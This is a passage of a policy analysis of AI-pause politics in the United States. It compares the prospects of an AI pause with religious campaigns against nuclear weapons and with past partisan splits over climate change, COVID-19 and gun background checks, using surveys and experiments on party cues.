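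Leicht answered that this requires a very particular balance of power, with the movement strong enough to get a pause through Congress but weak enough for officials to delay it through months or years of negotiation. He agreed that the movement would happen, but doubted that safety advocates could control its demands. In the same discussion, a commenter noted that the data centre bill already bans chip exports to countries without comparable laws. Leicht's article had called this inadequate because supply chains move and other countries already have chips.

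Alex McCoy, who worked on the left-wing side of Humans First, objects to Leicht's approach for a different reason. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, that organised groups of voters will shape what it does, and that safety advocates' concerns will be "left out" if they don't take part. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction from AI, says he is willing to take "side roads" through jobs, children and data centres to reach that subject.

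New York's moratorium supports part of each argument. Hochul is a centrist, so Leicht was wrong to think that all moderates would avoid a pause on data centres. But her order lasted one year, while the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez wanted three, and the public argument was mainly about energy costs and small towns. This is close to Leicht's prediction that moderates would adopt the movement's popular complaints but not its fear of catastrophe.

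Leicht's own plan starts with transparency and whistleblower protections, followed by independent audits and then narrow laws to fix any problems the audits find. Republicans could probably accept much of this more easily than a pause. But the reply raises the question of what a government should do if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous to build. Leicht leaves that to later, unspecified laws.

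## Churches and other religious bodies as voices heard by both sides

Unlike a party, a church can bring a campaign members who vote for several parties and meet every week. Its clergy have some authority over what those members think is right, and they can object to a weapon or a machine for nonpartisan reasons, such as the duty not to kill innocent people. In Zaller's model, a Republican has less reason to resist a warning from a bishop than the same warning from a Democratic senator, unless the bishop starts to look like a Democrat too.

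Clergy who talk about politics risk no longer being heard by both sides. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), more than half of Americans said religion plays a positive role in society, but most wanted churches to keep out of day-to-day politics and not endorse candidates.

### What the American Catholic bishops decided

In November 1980, the month Reagan was first elected, the American Catholic bishops agreed to write a pastoral letter, a formal statement of teaching, on war and peace. Joseph Bernardin, who became archbishop of Chicago in 1982, chaired the drafting committee. Its members included Thomas Gumbleton, a leader of the Catholic peace group Pax Christi, and John O'Connor, a former navy chaplain and then a bishop for the armed forces. The committee heard from scholars, soldiers and officials, including Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. The Jesuit magazine America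 praises this wide consultation as much as the letter itself.

The committee published three drafts between June 1982 and April 1983. The bishops adopted the final text on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9, according to an official summary from the United States Catholic Conference (1983).

*The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a letter from the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, applied two old rules of just-war theory. An attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and it must not do more harm than good. The bishops concluded that nobody may deliberately attack a city with nuclear weapons, even in retaliation, and they could imagine no situation that would justify using them first. They also doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited.

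Deterrence was harder to judge because it prevents war by threatening acts the bishops had just condemned. Pope John Paul II had told the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The bishops accepted it on strict conditions. The weapons could serve only to stop others from using theirs, the country should seek enough weapons for that purpose, not superiority, and it should judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely. These conditions did not fully answer the objections from either side. Pacifists replied that a threat to commit murder is wrong even if it works, while hawks replied that a threat the bishops would never allow anyone to carry out would not deter the Soviet Union.

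The bishops also recommended immediate, verifiable agreements between the two superpowers to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. Sojourners' *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let's Do It Again*, an article by former activists, calls this "a freeze by another name", although the bishops did not endorse the resolution then before Congress. The bishops told Catholics that the moral principles were binding but that people of good will could disagree about specific policies. A Catholic Republican could therefore reject the halt without rejecting the church.

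### How the Reagan administration lobbied the bishops

The White House began responding to the bishops' pastoral letter almost as soon as they had a draft. The National Security Council memo *Letter to Clare Boothe Luce Commenting on Draft Pastoral Letter* (July 1982) shows staff preparing criticisms for William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, to send to Luce, a prominent Catholic and former Republican congresswoman who had asked for his opinion. Clark was also Catholic, so he could argue with the bishops as a member of their church. When the bishops met that November, he sent them a seven-page letter.

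Clark wrote that the White House agreed with much of the draft but was "especially troubled" that it ignored American proposals for steep cuts in nuclear weapons. Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* says the administration's real worry was that criticism of deterrence would encourage the peace movement and build pressure for unilateral disarmament. Some bishops agreed with Clark. Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* reports that Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans wanted to scrap the document. He said it ignored the suffering of people under Communism and would draw the bishops into the presidential campaign. Sojourners says the White House also asked John Paul II to intervene, without success.

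In the third draft of their letter, the bishops' committee replaced "halt" with "curb", and newspapers credited the administration. Bryan Hehir, a priest who did much of the drafting, denied this and told a Harvard audience that most of the changes came from within the church, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bishops' Letter Author Claims Clergy Shift*. The full body of bishops, meeting in Chicago, then restored "halt". Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms* (1983) credits the administration with only two revisions, one of which acknowledged its interest in arms control.

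Conservatives also tried to tie the letter to the Democratic Party. *Catholic Bishops Plunge into Politics*, published on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, calls it a partisan attack on Reagan, meant to make "freezenik (pro-abortion) Democratic politicians" respectable before the 1984 election. Its evidence was that the bishops had taken advice from officials who had served Presidents Kennedy and Carter. But the bishops had also heard from Reagan's officials, and their other opinions did not fit one party. In *US bishops navigate new presidential administration*, Michaels (1981) expected them to clash with Reagan over military aid to El Salvador and welfare cuts, though Reagan agreed with them on abortion and public money for Catholic schools.

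This mixed record did not protect the bishops from charges of partisanship for long. In November 1984 they published a draft letter on poverty and the economy, and critics including Alexander Haig, Reagan's former secretary of state, said the bishops had adopted a version of the Democratic platform, according to Christianity Today's *U.S. Catholic Bishops Call Poverty a National Scandal*. Someone who had accepted their earlier letter on nuclear weapons as a moral judgement might then have come to see both letters as Democratic statements.

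### Whether Catholics followed their bishops

The letter reached far more people than a campaign leaflet could. The newspaper of the Archdiocese of Indianapolis (1983) printed the full text as a 20-page section. While the bishops were still drafting, Sojourners' *The Bishops' Pastoral Letter* predicted that most Catholics would not read much of it, but said it had got people in almost every parish talking about nuclear weapons, though this was an enthusiastic guess by a magazine that supported the cause.

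The priest and sociologist Andrew Greeley found better evidence in national surveys. The share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms rose from about a third in early 1983, just before the bishops adopted the letter, to more than half in early 1984. Among Protestants it stayed at about a third. If news about the arms race had caused the change, Protestant opinion should have shifted too. But the surveys asked about military spending, not about a halt. They also cannot show whether people were responding to the letter itself, to their priests or to the publicity about the quarrel with Reagan.

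A majority of Catholic voters chose Reagan in 1984, a larger share than in 1980. The bishops may have changed what many Catholics thought about weapons, but they did not persuade most of them to vote on that issue.

Catholic politicians were even harder to persuade. In an open letter to Bernardin, published in Crisis Magazine, a group of Catholic members of Congress thanked the bishops for their guidance but said that laymen were responsible for applying moral principles to policy. The House passed the Freeze resolution the day after the bishops voted, but it had been debating the text for weeks, so the bishops' final letter could have had little effect on the result. The earlier drafts may have made a yes vote easier for some Catholic members.

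### Reagan's speech to the evangelicals

Reagan made his own religious case against the Freeze on 8 March 1983, eight weeks before the bishops voted, in a speech to the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando, Florida. He spent much of the speech on abortion, school prayer and contraception for teenagers, where most of his audience already agreed with him. Then he called the Freeze a dangerous fraud that would reward the Soviet Union for its military build-up. He asked the ministers not to blame both superpowers equally, and called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

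In the speech, Reagan used religious language to signal his party's position to evangelical leaders. He presented the arms race as part of the struggle between good and evil, and neutrality between the superpowers as a moral mistake for Christians. Jerry Falwell, a Baptist preacher who led the conservative Moral Majority, also campaigned against the Freeze. But Billy Graham, the most famous American evangelist, had told Sojourners in 1979 that he could not see how nuclear war could be God's will.

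The association's own 1983 poll showed that most ordinary evangelicals disagreed with Reagan about the proposal. They could still trust him more than the Freeze's leaders, especially because they agreed with him about abortion. Evangelicals also had no body like the bishops' conference, which settled on a single position after two years of argument. Both supporters and opponents of the proposal could therefore find a well-known preacher to endorse their position.

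Other American denominations went further than the Catholics. Two Lutheran bodies called for the elimination of nuclear weapons, and the main organisation of Reform Jewish congregations took part in the Freeze campaign. In 1986 the United Methodists rejected deterrence altogether. Sojourners treats such statements as a major reason for the later arms treaties. But most of the statements came from leaders, and a resolution at a national meeting is poor evidence of what ordinary members believed.

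### Dutch churches and a governing party

The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council had more direct influence on a government. The Catholic Church and several Protestant churches founded it in 1966, and in 1977 it began a campaign to rid the world of nuclear weapons, starting with those in the Netherlands. Many of its about 400 local groups met in parishes. The country's main governing party was the Christian Democratic Appeal, an alliance of Catholics and Protestants, so the party's voters and members of parliament heard about disarmament from people they knew at church.

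In 1979 NATO asked the Netherlands to take 48 cruise missiles. The Christian Democrats and their Liberal partners held 77 of the 150 seats in parliament, so three rebels could defeat them. That December ten Christian Democrats voted with the opposition against the missiles. They did not bring down the government, but it put off its decision, then delayed again in 1984. It agreed to take the missiles in November 1985, despite a petition with about 3.7 million signatures. The Soviet–American treaty of 1987 abolished this type of missile before any had arrived in the Netherlands.

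The campaign therefore got a six-year delay, which turned out to be long enough. It never persuaded the Christian Democrats as a party to refuse the missiles, and they gained seats at the 1986 election after accepting them. The churches were also divided, and Christians who wanted East and West to disarm together formed their own interchurch committee to oppose the council.

### The Church of England votes no

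In Britain, a Church of England working party chaired by John Baker, the Bishop of Salisbury, reached much the same conclusions as CND. Its report, *The Church and the Bomb*, published in October 1982, recommended that Britain give up its own nuclear weapons unilaterally but stay in NATO. Labour was about to fight an election on a similar policy, while many of the Church's most regular worshippers voted Conservative.

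The General Synod, the Church's elected assembly, debated the report in February 1983. Robert Runcie, the Archbishop of Canterbury, argued that unilateral disarmament would weaken the chances of an agreement with the Soviet Union. The synod rejected unilateral disarmament by 338 votes to 100, but voted more narrowly that Britain should never be the first to use nuclear weapons. The unilateralists won 23 per cent of the vote, and the same share of the public had supported unilateral disarmament in MORI's survey the month before.

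That match was partly a coincidence, but a church with members in every party will probably find it difficult to back a policy that most voters in every party reject. The American bishops had an easier task recommending a mutual halt, which large majorities already supported. Church endorsement helped the halt more than it helped the unpopular policy, and the synod's vote gave Conservatives a respectable authority to quote against that policy.

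### What religious bodies have asked for on AI

Most religious statements on AI ask for ethical rules rather than a pause. In 2020 the Vatican's academy for bioethics, Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which lists six principles, including transparency and accountability. A member of Israel's Chief Rabbinate council and the Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah endorsed it in 2023. In 2024, leaders of Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh and other communities signed it in Hiroshima. Companies that want to build AI as fast as possible can also sign, because the principles are voluntary and do not limit how capable a system may become.

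The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in 2023 that asked leaders to develop, regulate and use AI with great care. In May 2025 two evangelical pastors with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, went further in an open letter to him. They wanted America to lead in useful AI tools, but not to build machines smarter than humans that nobody knew how to control. Moore and Rodriguez wrote as the president's friends, but their demand was close to the one in the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which the papal adviser Paolo Benanti signed.

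The Vatican's position on AI has become stronger. Two Vatican departments insisted in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis, that humans must stay responsible for what AI does. His American successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, the most authoritative kind of letter a pope normally writes. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), he called for robust regulation and asked developers to work for the common good and not for profit, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026). He also wanted the technology to slow down (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*).

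| Statement | What it asks for | Would it slow AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Call, 2020 | Voluntary principles for designing and using AI | No |
| Southern Baptist resolution, 2023 | Careful development, regulation and use | Not directly |
| Evangelical pastors' letter to Trump, 2025 | No machines smarter than humans that nobody can control | Yes, for the most advanced systems |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026 | Robust regulation and slower development | Yes, but a slowdown is not a halt |
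| Leo's speech to AI experts, October 2026 | International institutions with shared standards and independent oversight | Only if those institutions decided to |

Leo gave the October speech at a Vatican meeting that the Future of Life Institute helped to sponsor, but he did not use it to ask for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reports that he said the ethical principles were already known and the "most urgent" need was for institutions to put them into practice. Campaigners have reason to welcome this, because an international body with real powers could one day order a pause, but they cannot honestly count him as a supporter of a pause.

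Pope Leo's concerns are also much wider than theirs. In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family, according to *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* by Gioino (2026). Many conservatives worry about the family and many progressives worry about domination by companies, so he can appeal to both. As with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which several religious groups endorsed, agreement with such a long list is weak evidence of support for any one item.

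### Religion and party in the United States

Several American religious groups lean strongly toward one party. According to Pew Research Center, 70 per cent of evangelical Protestants and 73 per cent of Mormons are Republicans or lean Republican, while 72 per cent of members of historically Black Protestant churches and 66 per cent of Jewish Americans are Democrats or lean Democratic. A rabbi and an evangelical pastor who sign the same letter can reach both parties, though either of them alone would mostly reach one.

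Catholics are the large exception, with 49 per cent leaning Republican and 44 per cent Democratic in the same figures. Catholic voters split almost evenly in 2020 but preferred Trump by 12 points in 2024, Catholic News Agency reports. The national balance hides a division by ethnicity. White Catholics favoured Republicans for the House in 2026, whereas every other religious group except White evangelicals was evenly split or favoured Democrats (Smith, 2026, *Religious Groups Differ Widely in Their 2026 Midterm Preferences*). Many individual parishes must therefore lean clearly one way.

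People can also come to associate a pope with a political party. In April 2026 Pope Leo condemned war in terms many took as criticism of Trump's war on Iran, and Trump called him "WEAK on Crime". Leo had also objected to how the United States treated migrants, according to PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics*. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*, by Smith (2026), shows what happened to his reputation.

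| Catholics' view of Pope Leo | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, favourable | 89% | 84% |
| Republicans, favourable | 84% | 72% |
| Party gap, favourable | 5 points | 12 points |
| Democrats, unfavourable | 2% | 5% |
| Republicans, unfavourable | 6% | 22% |

AI probably had little to do with this change, because the second survey began the day after Leo presented the encyclical. Most Catholic Republicans still liked him, and about a third thought Trump had been too critical of him. But 39 per cent said Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration, which gives them a reason to discount what he says about AI.

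The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares Pope Leo's letter with Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change. The comparison is discouraging for campaigners. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans shortly before and after Francis's letter and found that liberals and conservatives who had heard of it were further apart on climate change than those who had not. Conservative Catholics who knew about it tended to think less of Francis as an authority on the subject. The letter did not close the divide, though it may not have caused it, since people who follow the news are more likely both to hear about an encyclical and to know their party's position.

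Climate change already had a party label in 2015, but AI had none as clear when Leo wrote. He may be giving it one by disagreeing with Trump in public. On 28 September 2026, two weeks after Trump's "hoax" remark, Leo told reporters that experts' concerns about AI were not "fake news". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) describes this as an apparent rebuke of Trump. Leo also said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. He named no party and called for political leaders and AI companies to meet, but a Catholic who saw only the headline would have learned that the pope and the president were on opposite sides.

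### What polls and politicians show so far

Pollsters have rarely asked what religious Americans want governments to do about AI. Lifeway Research (2026) surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers in September 2025 and found that 61 per cent were worried about AI's influence on Christianity. *Over 60% of churchgoers worried about AI's influence on Christianity, survey shows*, by Kumar (2026), reports that the share was 67 per cent among those with evangelical beliefs and 55 per cent among the rest. The more worried group was therefore largely Republican. But the question was about the faith, and someone who dislikes sermons written by a chatbot may have no opinion on safety tests or a pause. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity* reports that 42 per cent of churchgoers wanted to hear a sermon applying biblical principles to AI and 43 per cent did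 not, so a pastor who preached about AI could expect some resistance even without mentioning policy.

After the encyclical, the director of the Elon University Poll said that several of its themes resonated with many Americans, though far from all. His examples, in Beecher Local's *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026), came from a North Carolina survey in April, before Leo had published the encyclical. They suggest that Leo was saying what many people already thought, but they cannot show that he persuaded anyone. Nobody seems to have repeated Greeley's comparison of Catholics and Protestants for AI.

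There is also no good evidence that religious leaders have changed how American legislators vote on AI. The Dutch churches could influence a government because it depended on a few members of a Christian party who took their churches' advice seriously. Catholics in Congress belong to both parties, and those who objected to the bishops' letter in the 1980s showed that a politician can respect a church and still reject its policy. Evangelical leaders may have more influence over Republicans, who need evangelical votes, and Moore and Rodriguez could write to Trump without being suspected of wanting Democrats to win. But they were speaking for themselves, and Trump still opposed strict rules for AI companies 18 months later.

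## How long agreement between parties lasts

Republican and Democratic voters have agreed about public dangers before and later disagreed. They moved apart on climate change over about 25 years and on COVID-19 within weeks. Large majorities of both parties still agree on background checks for gun buyers, but Congress has never passed the law they favour. In the table, the climate figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* and the rest from the Pew Research Center.

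| Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pollution is the main cause of rising temperatures | 2001: Democrats 72%, Republicans 52% | 2026: Democrats 90%, Republicans 28% | 20, then 62 points |
| COVID-19 is a major threat to Americans' health | March 2020: Democrats 59%, Republicans 33% | July 2020: Democrats 85%, Republicans 46% | 26, then 39 points |
| Private gun sales should require a background check | September 2019: Democrats 93%, Republicans 82% | April 2021: Democrats 92%, Republicans 70% | 11, then 22 points |

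### Climate change

In 2001 most Republicans and most Democrats blamed human activity for global warming, much as most supporters of both parties now want AI regulated. Over the next 25 years the Democratic share rose by 18 points and the Republican share fell by 24. The share of Democrats who told Gallup they worried a great deal about climate change averaged 49 per cent from 2009 to 2016 and has averaged 69 per cent since 2017. The Republican average fell from 15 to 11 per cent over the same periods, and the 2026 figure of 6 per cent was a record low.

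The parties have not returned to agreement on climate change. In the decade that Pew has been asking whether the federal government should do more about it, the gap between them has never been less than 51 points, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

Politicians took longer to divide than this might suggest. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries such as China or seriously harmed the American economy. President George W. Bush, a Republican, rejected the Kyoto climate treaty in 2001, while Al Gore, the Democrat he had just defeated, became the country's best-known climate campaigner. But John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, still wanted a legal limit on emissions. When the House passed such a limit in 2009, only eight Republicans voted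 for it.

Most researchers think that politicians' messages did much to divide voters. The sociologist Riley Dunlap concluded this in a report for Gallup, according to Big Think's *Gallup Analysis*. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that public concern rose and fell mainly with politicians' statements and the state of the economy. Extreme weather had no clear effect. But politicians also respond to voters, so matching timing doesn't prove that politicians led opinion.

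Republican voters who grew more sceptical about climate change may have been reacting to Democrats more than following their own leaders. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) found that changes in Republican scepticism were especially strongly correlated with how often Democratic politicians featured in climate coverage. If they are right, a campaign led by Bernie Sanders for an AI pause could lose Republican support even if Republican politicians said little about it.

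Objections to the proposed remedies for climate change mattered as well. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, asked Republicans whether they agreed with a forecast of rising temperatures. When the forecast came with a free-market solution, 55 per cent agreed, but only 22 per cent did when the solution was government regulation. People who dislike the idea of pausing AI development may similarly come to doubt that AI is dangerous. Oil and coal companies, which would have paid much of the cost of cutting emissions, also spent years encouraging doubt about climate science.

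Direct experience has had a smaller effect. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, the share who worried a great deal about global warming was at least 5 points higher than the year before. The party gap remained, perhaps because people cannot tell what caused a warm winter just by living through it.

### COVID-19

The party gap on COVID-19 was already 26 points in mid-March 2020, about eight weeks after doctors confirmed the first American case. President Trump had played down the danger, and on 28 February he called Democrats' criticism of his response "their new hoax". *Elusive Consensus* (Green et al., 2020) found that Democrats in Congress tweeted about the virus more often and stressed public health and workers, while Republicans in Congress put more emphasis on China and businesses.

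Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans between 20 and 23 March 2020. Party predicted people's health precautions, worries and policy preferences more consistently than anything else they measured. Some of the early gap could have reflected real differences in risk, since Covid-19 hit New York and other Democratic cities first. But by the autumn it was spreading widely in Republican areas, and the parties remained far apart.

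The remedies were also unusually disruptive. Governments closed businesses and schools within days, in an election year, so people had to decide almost immediately whether the danger justified closing them. An AI pause would at first mainly hurt companies and investors, which gives voters less reason to take sides quickly. That could change if many people came to depend on regular improvements in AI for their work.

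Trump later could not easily change his supporters' minds about COVID-19 vaccines. His government had paid for their rapid development, but some of the crowd booed when he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021. If Republicans come to see limits on AI as a Democratic cause, some might keep opposing those limits even if Trump later supports them.

### Background checks for gun buyers

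Licensed gun dealers must check whether a buyer has a criminal record or another legal bar to owning a gun, but many private sellers do not have to. In January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut, Pew found that 85 per cent of Americans wanted checks on private sales and sales at gun shows. Support was about the same in both parties.

That April a Democratic and a Republican senator proposed extending the checks to gun shows and online sales. Their amendment won 54 votes, six fewer than it needed to overcome a filibuster. Fifty of the 55 senators on the Democratic side voted for it, as did four of the 45 Republicans. That is a gap of 82 percentage points, although the question hardly divided voters.

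Organised interests explain much of the difference. The National Rifle Association, which had accepted background checks at gun shows in 1999, campaigned against the amendment. People who put gun rights first were also more likely to give money to groups working on the issue, so a Republican senator could expect more trouble from this committed minority than from a majority who cared less. AI companies have fewer committed voters behind them, but they can spend heavily on elections.

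Voter agreement on background checks for gun buyers lasted partly because the checks inconvenience most people very little. A buyer with a clean record fills in a form and usually waits a few minutes. Repeated mass shootings also kept reminding people of the harm. Even so, Republican support fell by 12 points between 2019 and 2021, in a period when Democrats took control of the White House and the Senate.

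Large poll majorities for background checks also shrank in ballot campaigns. In 2016 Nevada approved checks on private sales with just over 50 per cent of the vote, and Maine rejected them by about 52 to 48. Years of favourable polls had not led Congress to expand checks either. It passed a narrower law in 2022, only after a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, weeks earlier. The law added checks for buyers under 21, and 15 Republican senators voted for it.

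### Experiments on what politicians say about AI

No published experiment appears to have told Americans that Trump or either party supports or opposes an AI pause and measured whether their own views changed. The closest large study tested politicians' arguments about AI without naming a party. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, and randomly assigned them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, or to read no statement.

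| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

Among respondents given no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions. The pessimistic politician's statement persuaded some people that governments should act, but did not make them significantly more willing to take part in a campaign. About 43 per cent of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent did so on the petition website.

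The statements tended to weaken people's existing beliefs, and the effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue may reduce polarisation. That is a reasonable reading of their results, but real politicians belong to parties, which gives listeners a reason to accept or reject an argument before considering it. The effects also faded. When 2,991 respondents answered a second survey about two months later, their support for intervention no longer differed by which statement they had read.

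Two other experiments are related to this question. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulation, and it made little difference who delivered them. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment that told people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates. Among 1,477 respondents who much preferred the Republican Party, 41 per cent agreed that governments should immediately stop and forbid powerful AI for the time being. But this experiment linked parties to misconduct, not to a position on AI.

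#### A poll that named the parties

A poll in *CAP Utilites and Data Centers Polling* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, attributed proposals about AI to members of each party. A pause on new data centres, attributed to "some Democrats", had the support of 95 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 22 per cent of Trump voters. A proposal that AI companies voluntarily build their own power stations, attributed to "some Republicans", had the support of 93 per cent of Trump voters and 17 per cent of Harris voters.

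These gaps of 73 and 76 points are far wider than those in most AI polls. But nobody saw the same proposals without a party name, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the label. The content of the proposals also mattered. When "some Democrats" wanted AI companies to pay the full cost of their power, 42 per cent of Trump voters agreed. Adding a requirement to use clean energy cut this to 24 per cent, even though the proposal was still attributed to Democrats.

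#### Evidence from vaccines and other issues

The COVID-19 vaccines provide a closer test of party cues about a new technology. Pink and colleagues (2021) showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans either a neutral message or one in which Republican or Democratic politicians endorsed vaccination. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7 per cent higher than those who saw the Democratic one. The effect was worthwhile but much too small to close the gap between the parties.

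Trump's endorsement may influence people more than those of other Republicans. In a randomised Politico/Public First experiment, the typical Trump supporter would accept about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. Trump's opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him. If Trump endorsed limits on AI, the limits would therefore probably gain support among Republicans and lose some among Democrats.

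Experiments like these may exaggerate what happens outside a survey, where people hear many messages and ignore most of them. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) used actual news coverage and found that it barely changed most people's policy views. *Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026) reports that people also rely less on party cues when they have clear information about a policy, though encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference.

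Chong and Mullinix (2019), in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, found that party cues have less influence on opinions about policies that people can easily recognise as liberal or conservative. Required safety testing of AI is a government rule for business, a familiar kind of policy on which many voters already have views. A treaty to stop companies training larger AI models is harder to recognise as liberal or conservative, so party cues probably influence opinion on it more than on safety testing.

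### What could pull Republican and Democratic voters apart on AI

Trump has identified himself with the AI industry more closely than any president identified with gun makers. His December 2025 order against state AI laws "clarified the ideological alignments around AI", according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). The effect may already be visible among his strongest supporters. In a January 2026 poll, 55 per cent of Trump voters who called themselves MAGA Republicans supported a data centre in their area, compared with 38 per cent of other Trump voters and 36 per cent of Harris voters. In the Harris Poll reported by Axios (2026), 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

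Republican politicians who disagree with Trump face pressure. His administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed a state AI safety bill, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). The conservative columnist Daniel Horowitz complains in Blaze Media's *Big Tech’s AI boom hits voters hard — and Democrats pounce* that Trump's support for data centres "silences the conservative grassroots". He thinks Republicans would be in open revolt if Harris had promoted data centres as aggressively.

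Many Democrats want to keep campaigning on AI. In *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, Mills and Curi (2026) describe public anxiety about AI as a rallying cry for the next presidential race. If the climate research is a guide, such a campaign could push Republicans away as well as attract Democrats.

Carsey and Layman found that people who do not care much about an issue are likely to adopt their party's view of it, and AI matters little to most voters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, in which only 1 per cent of voters said AI had driven their vote, the lowest figure for any option. AI may come to matter more to voters, since Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked it only 30th of 40 issues in March but found it rising faster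 than any other.

### What could keep them together

Republican voters have reasons of their own to worry about AI. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that supports regulation, found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies. Voters also agreed more with statements by Pope Leo and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. If a Democrat proposed such regulation, these voters would still have conservative arguments for it.

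Local harm could have the same effect as mass shootings have had on background checks, but few people have experienced it. Only 8 per cent of those who opposed data centres knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Most opponents must be relying on news, conversation or general distrust of technology companies, and their views could change if their party's message does. Someone whose own electricity bill has risen is harder to persuade. People might not experience local harm from a loss of control over an AI system until it was too late to pause.

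Neither party has a settled position. Clara Ence Morse, a reporter, told PBS that how liberal or conservative politicians are predicts their views on abortion but not on AI. In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a firm Trump supporter, proposed strict rules for data centres, while New York's Democratic governor would not yet say whether she would sign a pause, according to Grist (2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican who lost Michigan's Senate race to Abdul El-Sayed, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Several likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided endorsing Sanders's demand for a pause, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

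In May 2026 Saunders identified factions for and against AI among both parties' politicians and donors, but did not expect this arrangement to last. The industry's Republican supporters were better coordinated than its Democratic ones, through donors and direct access to the White House. Sceptics in the two parties often criticise the same companies but propose different remedies. They could therefore continue to agree in speeches but disagree over the details of a bill.

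Support for rules on AI so far looks most like support for background checks, in that a majority of each party is in favour and an organised industry opposes strong laws. Support for a pause could fall faster, because a pause would cost more and its best-known sponsor is Sanders.

### Signs to watch

Polls that repeat the same question will give the most useful evidence of whether the parties are dividing over AI as they did over climate change. The table gives starting points for that comparison.

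| Measure | Latest figures | Sign of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | Democrats 80%, Republicans 58%, summer 2026 | A gap above 32 points, or a Republican share below half |
| Support a data centre within three miles of home (Public First) | Harris voters 22%, Trump voters 34%, July 2026 | Trump voters' support rises while Harris voters' support falls |
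| Prefer one party on AI (NBC News) | Republicans 20%, Democrats 19%, March 2026 | Most voters name a party, and each side names its own |
| Senate votes to keep state AI laws | Gap of about 2 points, July 2025 | Most Republicans vote against most Democrats |

The limit of 32 points allows for chance. Each gap in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a change in the gap between two independent surveys would have a margin of about 10 points (the square root of 7² + 7²). Annenberg interviewed many of the same people twice, which should make smaller changes detectable.

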